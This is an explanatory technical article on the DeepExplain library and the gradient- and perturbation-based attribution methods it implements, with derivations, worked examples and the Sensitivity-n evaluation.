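# DeepExplain: a library of gradient and perturbation attribution methods for neural networks

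## What DeepExplain computes and how it is used

DeepExplain is a Python library that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. It works with TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and with Keras, a simpler interface that can run on top of TensorFlow. Marco Ancona wrote the library at ETH Zurich, alongside research with Enea Ceolini, Cengiz Öztireli and Markus Gross. It offers seven scoring methods, most taken directly from other researchers' papers, through a single function, so a user can run several on the same network and compare the results.

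*A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the research, dates from November 2017. It compared six such methods and linked to the code. A revision by the same four authors, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2018), was written for ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and added a new test of the methods called Sensitivity-n. Montavon, Tsang and Ancona (2017) also shared a session, *Methods 1*, at a workshop on interpreting deep networks at NeurIPS 2017, another large conference in the field.

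### Attributions and baselines

A neural network can be treated as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. An image classifier, for example, takes pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns one score per class. To explain a result, the user first picks one score as the target output $S_c$. This is usually the score of the correct class, though a wrong class that the network keeps choosing can be just as informative. Each input feature then gets an attribution, a number $R_i$ that measures how much the feature contributed to $S_c$ for this one input. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The attributions form an attribution map when arranged in the shape of the input, and Ancona draws positive values in red and negative values in blue.

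A feature's contribution has to be measured relative to something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly imagine its absence. A network needs a number for every input feature, so features can't simply be left out. The usual workaround is a baseline, an input that stands for absent features, often a black image or all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and that the network scores near zero.

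Using zero to represent a missing input is a convention, and it doesn't always work well. When zero means black, a pixel that really is black looks the same as a missing one. Zero also doesn't always mean black. For their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues rescaled the images so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1. On these images, DeepExplain's default baseline of zero is a mid-grey that matches neither the background nor the stroke.

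Once there is a baseline $\bar{x}$, one can ask whether the books balance. A method has completeness if its attributions always satisfy

$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x}).$$

If the network scores the image at 9 and the baseline at 1, the attributions must sum to 8. Other papers call this property summation-to-delta, conservation or efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most desirable when the output is used as a number, such as an insurance premium that a model computes from credit data.

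### From slopes to contributions

Five of the seven methods are based on the gradient. The partial derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives for all features. TensorFlow already computes gradients efficiently because training a network requires them. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass (backpropagation) computes every partial derivative, however many features there are.

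The oldest and simplest use of this is saliency, which keeps only the size of each slope:

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A high saliency score means that a small change to the feature would change the output a lot. Saliency takes the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

It also answers a different question from the one most users have in mind. In the ICLR version of their paper, Ancona and colleagues show this with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a resulting capital of

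$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose someone has put 100,000 euros into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are the right figures for deciding where the next euro should go, and they favor the second investment. But the first investment supplied 105,000 of the total capital of 115,000, and the second supplied 10,000, so the first matters far more by this measure. (The paper misprints the 10,000 as 1,000.) Ancona and colleagues call the slopes local attributions and the contributions relative to a baseline global attributions. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) later adopted the same distinction.

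"Local" and "global" usually mean something different elsewhere. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) themselves use the more common sense, in which "local" refers to explaining one particular decision and "global" to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Everything DeepExplain computes is local in that sense.

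To get from a slope to a contribution, the obvious move is to multiply by the feature's value. That is Gradient × Input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the investments, it returns the correct values of 105,000 and 10,000. With a zero baseline, so does every other method in the library except saliency, because they are all equivalent when the model is linear. Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope at one point can be badly unrepresentative. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so saliency and Gradient × Input both give the feature a score of zero, even though the output's entire increase came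 from moving $x$ from the baseline of 0 to 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which accounts for the whole change. Completeness holds in general because of the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it would also hold for other paths, so the straight line is one possible choice.

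DeepExplain approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, 100 by default. This is often enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient to come within 5% of the integral, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), a study of text classification, used 300 steps because accuracy hardly improved beyond that. Users can check whether they have enough steps by testing for completeness. If the attributions don't add up to roughly the change in output, more steps are needed.

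The two remaining gradient-based methods are ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. ε-LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation with the epsilon rule) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's weighted input. DeepLIFT, which DeepExplain offers in its "Rescale" variant, uses a similar backward pass to distribute the difference between the network's activations at the input and at the baseline.

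### Switching features off

The other two methods ignore slopes altogether. They change the input and watch the output. Occlusion, in its plainest form, sets one feature at a time to zero:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]}).$$

Occlusion is easy to understand and directly measures a real effect on the output, but it goes wrong when features interact. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 3). Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output being explained.

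Shapley values deal with this by averaging over circumstances. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players, and the attribution version treats features as the players:

$$R_i = \sum_{A \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(N - |A| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[S_c(x_{A \cup \{i\}}) - S_c(x_A)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of all $N$ features, and $x_A$ is the input with every feature outside the set $A$ at its baseline value. If all features start at baseline and are switched on one by one in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $A$ come before feature $i$, and the bracket is the change in output when $i$ is then switched on. For the minimum function, the output changes only when the second feature is switched on, and each feature is second half the time, so each gets ½. Integrated Gradients instead gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0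 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

Ancona and colleagues favour Shapley values because no other method satisfies both completeness and four other conditions, such as giving zero attribution to a feature the network ignores. An exact calculation needs the network's output for all $2^N$ subsets of the $N$ features, which meant 262,144 evaluations per patient record for a medical model with 18 inputs. DeepExplain therefore estimates the average from random samples. The estimate is unbiased, so more samples bring it closer to the true value, but it is still slow. For 50 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, they reported about 6 million evaluations and four hours of computing.

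The methods differ enough in how much computation they need to determine which one is practical. The names and defaults below come from Ancona's README for the library, which ecosyste.ms' *DeepExplain* page reproduces.

| Method | Name in the code | Settings (default) | Work per input with n features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | `saliency` | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × Input | `grad*input` | none | one forward and one backward pass |
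| ε-LRP | `elrp` | `epsilon` (0.0001) | one forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | `deeplift` | `baseline` (zero) | the same, plus a forward pass on the baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | `intgrad` | `steps` (100), `baseline` (zero) | one forward and one backward pass per step |
| Occlusion | `occlusion` | `window_shape` (1), `step` (1) | about n forward passes |
| Shapley value sampling | `shapley_sampling` | `samples`, `sampling_dims` | samples × n runs |

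For a 784-pixel digit, Gradient × Input takes one backward pass and Integrated Gradients takes 100. Occlusion takes about 784 forward passes, and Shapley sampling with 100 samples per feature takes 78,400 runs. On colour images, the `sampling_dims` setting can cut the number of Shapley sampling runs to a third by treating a pixel's three colour values as one feature.

### One call to `explain()`

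DeepExplain runs on version 1 of TensorFlow, in which a program first describes a computation as a graph of symbols, called tensors, and only afterwards feeds numbers through it in a session. This is why the library's one main function asks for both symbols and data. To find out which pixels spoke for "seven" in a network that sorts digits into ten classes, a user might write:

```python
with DeepExplain(session=sess) as de:
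    logits = digit_model(X)
    maps = de.explain('intgrad', logits, X, images, ys=labels, steps=300)
```

The first argument names the method. Next comes the target tensor, here the ten class scores, and then the input tensor `X`, the symbol for the image. `images` holds the actual data, as an array whose first dimension counts the images even when there is only one. The target weights, `ys`, hold a row of ten numbers for each image, with a 1 for the class of interest and 0 everywhere else, and DeepExplain multiplies the scores by them so that only the score for "seven" is left. What comes back is an array of attributions in the same shape as `images`. (The line that builds the model has to sit inside the `with` block.)

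Leaving out `ys` is an easy mistake because the call still works, but it then explains the sum of all ten scores, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. An earlier README, in a GitHub copy of *DeepExplain*, has "average" instead of "sum". The later wording is right, since TensorFlow adds up the outputs before differentiating. A still older copy of *DeepExplain* has no `ys` argument and no Shapley sampling, so code from the library's early days may look different.

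Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the README, Ancona recommends targeting the raw scores instead of the probabilities, probably because each probability depends on the scores of all the classes. The probability of "seven" can rise just because the score for "one" fell.

A language model usually starts by looking up each word's vector in an embedding table. Gradients don't flow back through this lookup, so users who pass word indices as input get an error (`None values not supported`). They should instead pass the embedding's output and sum the attributions over each word's vector. Ancona and colleagues did this for film reviews, where each word had a vector of 32 numbers.

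Occlusion results depend heavily on the window size. Hiding one pixel at a time is slow on large images and can understate a pixel's importance, since its neighbours often carry the same information. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of various sizes, the attributions highlighted the main subject only with the larger squares. No single size is correct, so an occlusion map is hard to interpret without knowing its window size. Unlike the gradient-based methods, occlusion does not support models with more than one input.

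Each call to `explain()` adds new operations to TensorFlow's graph, so calling it in a loop gets progressively slower. For repeated use, the library has a separate Explainer interface, in which `get_explainer()` builds the operations once and `run()` reuses them on each new batch.

In the README, Ancona places the strictest limits on ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. Ancona recommends ε-LRP only for networks whose nonlinear steps are ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped function that passes through zero), and rules out DeepLIFT for networks with multiplicative units, such as the gates in an LSTM, a type of network for sequences. Both methods may also give slightly different results from their inventors' own code, because DeepExplain computes them differently, as gradients with a modified chain rule.

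## How ε-LRP and DeepLIFT become modified gradients

ε-LRP and DeepLIFT began as recipes for passing a score backwards through a network, and neither recipe looks much like a derivative. Ancona and colleagues proved that both can run on the ordinary backpropagation that TensorFlow uses for gradients, with one ingredient replaced. The proof is short, and the replaced ingredient accounts for much of the methods' behaviour, including the cases where ε-LRP breaks down.

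### The original propagation rules

Both rules apply to networks in which each unit $j$ adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, and then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, $x_j = f(z_j)$. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ji} = w_{ji}x_i$ to $z_j$.

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives the target output a "relevance" equal to its own value, $S_c(x)$, and gives every other output zero. Each unit then splits its relevance among the units that feed it:

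$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j.$$

If a unit with relevance 8 and no bias received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. When there is a bias, it takes a share of the relevance too, and that share never reaches the input features. (The paper prints the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input. The proof counts it once, as here.)

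DeepLIFT shares out a difference instead of a value. It runs the network on the baseline as well, records every activation, and starts from $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$. With bars marking the values from the baseline run, the Rescale rule is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji} - \bar{z}_{ji}}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}\; r_j.$$

The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels, and the inputs receive the whole difference.

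### Replacing one part of the chain rule

An input feature influences the output along many paths through the network. For each path, the ordinary chain rule multiplies all the weights and the slopes $f'(z)$ of the nonlinearities along it. The partial derivative is the sum of these products over all paths. Backpropagation computes this sum without listing the paths.

Ancona and colleagues keep this structure but allow any function $g(z)$ in place of the slope:

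$$\frac{\partial^g x_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_{ic}} \Big(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Big).$$

Here $P_{ic}$ is the set of paths from unit $i$ to unit $c$. Choosing $g = f'$ gives the ordinary derivative. Their Proposition 1 states that ε-LRP is the input multiplied by this modified derivative, with

$$g(z) = \frac{f(z)}{z}.$$

The proof works down from the output. The target unit has relevance $S_c = f(z_c)$. Ignoring ε, the propagation rule gives each unit $i$ just below it

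$$r_i = \frac{w_{ci}x_i}{z_c}\,f(z_c) = x_i\,w_{ci}\,g(z_c) = x_i\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Now suppose the result holds for every unit $j$ in some layer, so that $r_j = x_j\,\partial^g S_c/\partial x_j$. For a unit $i$ one layer down, the rule gives

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,x_j\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

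The middle step uses only $x_j = f(z_j)$, and the last step applies the modified chain rule. The result therefore holds at each layer, down to the input.

Proposition 2 states that DeepLIFT (Rescale) is $x - \bar{x}$ multiplied by a modified derivative with

$$g = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, define DeepLIFT's "multiplier" as a unit's contribution divided by its difference from the baseline. They show that multipliers combine along paths as partial derivatives do, so Ancona and colleagues only had to compare DeepLIFT with the modified gradient one operation at a time. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight $w_{ji}$, the same as the ordinary derivative. For a nonlinearity with a single input, DeepLIFT assigns the whole change in output to that input, so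 the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, which is $g$. When $z$ is very close to $\bar{z}$, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number near zero.

### What the proofs leave out

The proof of Proposition 1 treats ε as negligible. This is usually harmless, but it matters for units with very small inputs. With DeepExplain's default ε of 0.0001, a unit with $z = 0.001$ loses about 9% of the relevance passing through it. The documentation for Captum, a later attribution library for PyTorch, also makes an exception for ε when it describes LRP as conserving relevance.

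Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers, has more than one input, so neither formula for $g$ applies to it. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to handle it, and Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient, as DeepLIFT's public code did. This can break completeness. For example, if the inputs to a max operation are (3, 1) and their baseline values are (0, 2), the output rises by 1, from 2 to 3. The ordinary gradient assigns everything to the first input, which changed by 3, so the attributions add up to 3 instead of 1. According to the README for Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, this problem can occur when baselines aren't uniform but has caused little trouble in practice.

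The largest omission is RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule for nonlinearities. It separates the positive and negative parts of the change in a unit's input, $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$, and credits the positive part with its average effect over both orders of arrival:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(\bar z + \Delta^+) - f(\bar z)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(\bar z + \Delta^- + \Delta^+) - f(\bar z + \Delta^-)\big].$$

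The negative part's contribution is calculated the same way, with the roles of the two parts swapped. The minimum function, written as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, shows why this helps. At the input (1, 3) again, the ReLU receives +1 from $x_1$ and −3 from $x_2$. Adding the +1 first raises its output by 1, while adding it after the −3 changes nothing, so the positive part gets the average, ½. The negative part similarly gets −½. Since the ReLU is subtracted, $x_1$ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and $x_2$ gets 0 − (−½) = ½, which match the Shapley values. Rescale gives (1, 0).

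RevealCancel needs two multipliers at each unit, but ordinary backpropagation carries only one number, so the method doesn't fit the modified chain rule and DeepExplain omits it. This is a real loss, because RevealCancel chose pixels better than the other backpropagation methods Shrikumar and colleagues tested when they erased up to 157 pixels from MNIST digits to turn one digit into another. Switching layers to Rescale made the results worse. The Kundaje Lab README supports Proposition 2 by describing DeepExplain's results as identical to DeepLIFT with Rescale on linear layers, convolutions and single-input nonlinearities.

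### When the methods agree

Writing the methods in the same form makes it easy to see when two of them must give the same answer. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. So if ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, ε-LRP is the same as Gradient × Input. This is the first half of Proposition 3. Kindermans and colleagues had already shown it in 2016, as had Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues in *Not Just A Black Box*, an early description of DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that each layer's activation appears once as a denominator and once as a numerator, so all the intermediate activations cancel. Both versions of the result need the bias in the denominator.

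The other half of Proposition 3 is that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies $f(0) = 0$. In such a network, an all-zero input makes every $\bar{z}$ and $f(\bar{z})$ zero, so DeepLIFT's $g$ becomes $f(z)/z$.

Biases matter even in a network with one unit. Consider $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ at the input (2, 1), where the output is 1.5 and the output at the zero baseline is 0:

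| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 1 | 3 | (2, 1) |
| ε-LRP | 2 | 1 | 3 | (2, 1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (2, 1) |
| Occlusion-1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | (2, 1) |

The unit is on, so its slope and $f(z)/z = 1.5/1.5$ are both 1. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP therefore give each input an attribution equal to its value, and the attributions sum to more than the output by the size of the bias. DeepLIFT compares $z = 1.5$ with $\bar{z} = -1.5$ and gets $g = 1.5/3 = 0.5$. Integrated Gradients gets the same factor because the unit switches on halfway along the path from the baseline. Setting $x_1$ to zero switches the unit off and lowers the output by the full 1.5, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 1. Exact Shapley values happen to match DeepLIFT here. Without the bias,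 the unit stays on all the way from the baseline, and all the methods give the same attributions.

The same bias makes the Gradient × Input attributions jump. At (1, 0.49) the unit is off and both attributions are zero. At (1, 0.51) the output is only 0.01, but the attributions are 1 and 0.51. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained to recognise short DNA patterns, where Gradient × Input gave some weak matches far too much importance. On MNIST they found little difference between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, so the problem depends on the task.

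### Why DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT's $g$ is the average slope of one nonlinearity between its baseline input and its actual input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The two methods give the same attributions when a single layer of nonlinearities feeds a linear output, because each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the path. In deeper networks that rate usually varies, and the average of a product of slopes generally isn't the product of their averages, so the attributions can differ.

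The methods give different attributions even on a small network. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ and let the output be $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + h - 1)$, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 2). Between the baseline and this input, each unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT gives each unit $g = ½$. The first feature passes through one unit and gets $1 \times ½ = ½$. The second passes through both and gets $2 \times ½ \times ½ = ½$.

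Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path. The output unit stays off for the first two thirds of the path, since $h$ contributes nothing until halfway. Both units are on during the last third, so the average slope over the whole path is ⅓ for each feature, and the attributions are ⅓ and ⅔. Both methods' attributions sum to the full change of 1, but only DeepLIFT gives the features equal attributions.

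Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was usually good in practice, except in networks with multiplicative units, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness.

### Why ε-LRP fails with sigmoids

When $f(0) = 0$, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is also the average slope of $f$ from 0 to $z$. ε-LRP therefore behaves sensibly with tanh, because as $z$ approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, which is tanh's slope at zero.

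The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, has $f(0) = 0.5$. At $z = 0.01$ its output is about 0.5025, so the ratio $f(z)/z$, which ε-LRP uses in place of the derivative, is about 50, while the true derivative is about 0.25. At $z = -0.01$ the ratio is about −50, so a tiny change in the unit's input flips the sign of everything passed back through it. Only ε limits the size of the ratio, and the default of 0.0001 lets it reach about 5,000. DeepLIFT avoids this by subtracting the baseline output before dividing.

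Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has the same problem because its value at zero is about 0.69. In their MNIST networks with sigmoid or softplus units, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few pixels and produced no meaningful explanation. They suggested the exploding ratio as a likely cause but didn't test it separately. They claimed only that ε-LRP stops being a gradient-based method when the nonlinearity doesn't pass through the origin, not that gradient-based methods are better in general.

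### From formula to code

TensorFlow lets a programmer register a substitute derivative for chosen operations, a technique called gradient override. The paper includes a five-line example for ε-LRP. Condensed and with different names, it amounts to this:

```python
@ops.RegisterGradient("RatioGrad")
def ratio_grad(op, upstream):
    z, fz = op.inputs[0], op.outputs[0]
    return upstream * fz / (z + eps)
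```

During the backward pass, `upstream` holds the derivative arriving from the layers above. This function multiplies it by $f(z)/z$ instead of the $f'(z)$ used in ordinary backpropagation. Once the override covers every nonlinearity, TensorFlow's usual gradient function returns the modified derivatives, and multiplying them by the input gives the ε-LRP attributions. Linear layers don't need a new rule for each type. TensorFlow attaches an override to operations as it creates them, so DeepExplain users have to build their model inside the `with` block.

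The example differs from the definition of ε-LRP only in adding ε to $z$ whatever the sign of $z$. For slightly negative inputs, this moves the denominator towards zero instead of away from it. For example, tanh is almost equal to $z$ near zero. With ε = 0.0001, the code returns a factor of about 11 at $z = -0.00011$ and about −9 at $z = -0.00009$, and it divides by zero at $z = -0.0001$. The correct factor is 1 at all three points. If ε took the sign of $z$, the factor at $z = -0.0001$ would be a harmless ½.

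Few units will get a factor that is negative or above 2, about one in 10,000 if their inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. In a large network, that may still be enough to leave a few strange pixels. In the DeepExplain README on GitHub, Ancona requires ε to be greater than zero but doesn't specify how the library handles the sign, so anyone using ε-LRP on a tanh network would need to check the source code.

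### Later LRP rules and transformers

Even if ε-LRP on a ReLU network is only Gradient × Input, LRP's developers see reason to use LRP, largely because ε-LRP is one of several rules. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) list the version with ε set to zero as equivalent to Gradient × Input and treat it as one option for linear layers. They recommend a non-zero ε for sparser, less noisy attributions, and the γ-rule for emphasising positive contributions over negative ones.

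Zennit, an LRP library for PyTorch, also includes the αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. A common setting ignores the negative ones. In the ReLU example above, that setting divides the output of 1.5 between the positive contributions of 2 and 1, giving (1, 0.5), while ε-LRP gives (2, 1). Such rules change how relevance passes through the weights, so replacing the slope of the nonlinearity can't reproduce them. Zennit still implements them by overriding PyTorch's gradients, and it can apply different rules to different layers of a network.

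A drawback of this flexibility is that LRP can give different results for two arrangements of layers that compute the same function, whereas an ordinary gradient depends only on the function. Zennit's *Getting started* guide gives the example of a normalisation step placed before or after a linear layer, and the library rewrites such models into a standard form before applying LRP.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, need further rules to handle attention layers, normalisation steps and, often, gates that multiply two signals. The attention layers mix information between words using weights computed from those words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules only within attention and skipped the other main blocks. Achtibat and colleagues published a more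 efficient formulation, AttnLRP, in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) builds on AttnLRP to estimate which variables drive a forecasting model's predictions, computing relevance as the input times a modified gradient in one backward pass.

Most of the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list treat part of an operation as a constant during the backward pass, such as the attention weights in attention or the scaling factor in normalisation. GELU, a common transformer nonlinearity, has the form $f(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. Holding $\Phi(z)$ constant leaves a slope of $\Phi(z) = f(z)/z$, which is the $g$ of Proposition 1. GELU doesn't have the sigmoid's problem because $f(0) = 0$.

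Gradient × Input assigns the full $ab$ to each factor in a product $ab$, so the total is twice what it should be. The "half-rule" for gates corrects this by halving both attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues had proposed a rule for products in 2016 that reduces to the half-rule when the baseline is zero.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) supports many architectures with a different method, DynamicLRP, which goes backwards through the operations an automatic-differentiation library has recorded and redistributes relevance at each one.

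RelP applies the modified gradients inside language models. Researchers often use activation patching to test what a component does. They replace its activation on one sentence with its activation on another and measure the change in output, which is slow because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient, which is Gradient × Input with the other sentence as the baseline. RelP uses LRP's modified gradient instead. Both approximations take two forward passes and one backward pass.

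Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the shortcuts with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. RelP came closer to activation patching across eight models. For the outputs of the non-attention blocks in GPT-2 Large, its correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. The sentences all came from three templates, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks. On a separate grammar task in a smaller model, Pythia-70M, RelP found the relevant components about as well as Integrated Gradients, without repeated gradient steps.

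## What the Sensitivity-n tests measured

People usually judge attribution maps by eye and tend to favour maps that match their expectations. Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on visual judgement. Their first example is a handwritten zero classified by a convolutional network with sigmoid units. Integrated Gradients gives high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which looks sensible because a zero has no ink there. Occlusion-1, which hides one pixel at a time, gives a more scattered map that doesn't highlight the middle.

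To compare the maps, they set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the target score. The score changed faster at first with Occlusion-1's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with Integrated Gradients' ranking. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that several together do. If so, Occlusion-1 is better at describing each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing joint effects. One image isn't enough to confirm this, so they turned the idea into a property they could test.

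### Adding up attributions over sets of features

A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $A$ of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the change in output when all the features in $A$ go to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_A = 0]}).$$

If $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If $n = 1$, it is the definition of Occlusion-1. The earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ at the input (2, 1), shows the difference:

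| Features set to zero | Drop in output | Occlusion-1 total | Integrated Gradients total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Occlusion-1 is exact for $n = 1$ and wrong for $n = 2$, and Integrated Gradients is the reverse. No method could be exact on all three rows, because the first two require attributions of 1.5 and 1, which don't add up to the 1.5 required by the third.

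### A gap in Proposition 4

Ancona and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 4. They state that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT (Rescale) and Occlusion-1 satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task at hand.

When the output is a sum of terms $a_i x_i + b_i$, every method gives feature $i$ the attribution $a_i x_i$. Setting a group of features to zero then lowers the output by exactly the sum of their attributions, which proves the "if" half.

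For the "only if" half, they assume that every nonlinear model has two features that interact, meaning that removing both changes the output by something other than the sum of the two separate changes. Where such a pair exists, the argument works, as in the table above. But a nonlinear model doesn't need to have one. A counterexample, which isn't in the paper, is

$$S(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

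At the input (2, −3) the output is 2. The first unit is on, so its slope, its ratio $f(z)/z$ and its average slope from zero are all 1, while for the second unit they are all 0. All five methods therefore attribute 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, removing $x_2$ doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 2, so Sensitivity-n holds for $n = 1$ and $n = 2$. It also holds at every other input, even though the function is nonlinear.

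The proof shows that the features can't interact, so the output must be a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients are exact for all such sums, including curved ones like $\tanh(x_1) + \tanh(x_2)$. Gradient × Input isn't exact for all of them, because it uses only the slope at the input. It is exact at every input only if each feature's function is a straight line on each side of zero, as ReLU is. A perfect score for every $n$ is therefore evidence that the features act independently, which is a weaker condition than linearity.

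### Five methods on twelve networks

An image has too many possible sets of pixels to test them all, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of $n$ features for each input and each value of $n$. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the actual changes in output across those 100 sets. They varied $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per dataset.

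The correlation is a looser test than the property itself. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, but they don't have to be equal. Doubling every attribution would break Sensitivity-n but leave the correlation unchanged.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MLP with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or softplus | 97.9%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 98.1% |
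| MNIST digits | CNN with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or softplus | 99.1%, 98.8%, 98.6%, 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | CNN with ReLU | 80.5% |
| 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs | Inception V3, pre-trained | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | MLP with ReLU | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM | 87.3% |

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a stack of fully connected layers, and a CNN is a convolutional network. Some of these accuracies are modest, but Ancona and colleagues weren't aiming for the highest possible accuracy, since an attribution method should work on any model. They treated each pixel's three colour values together as one feature, and each word as one feature.

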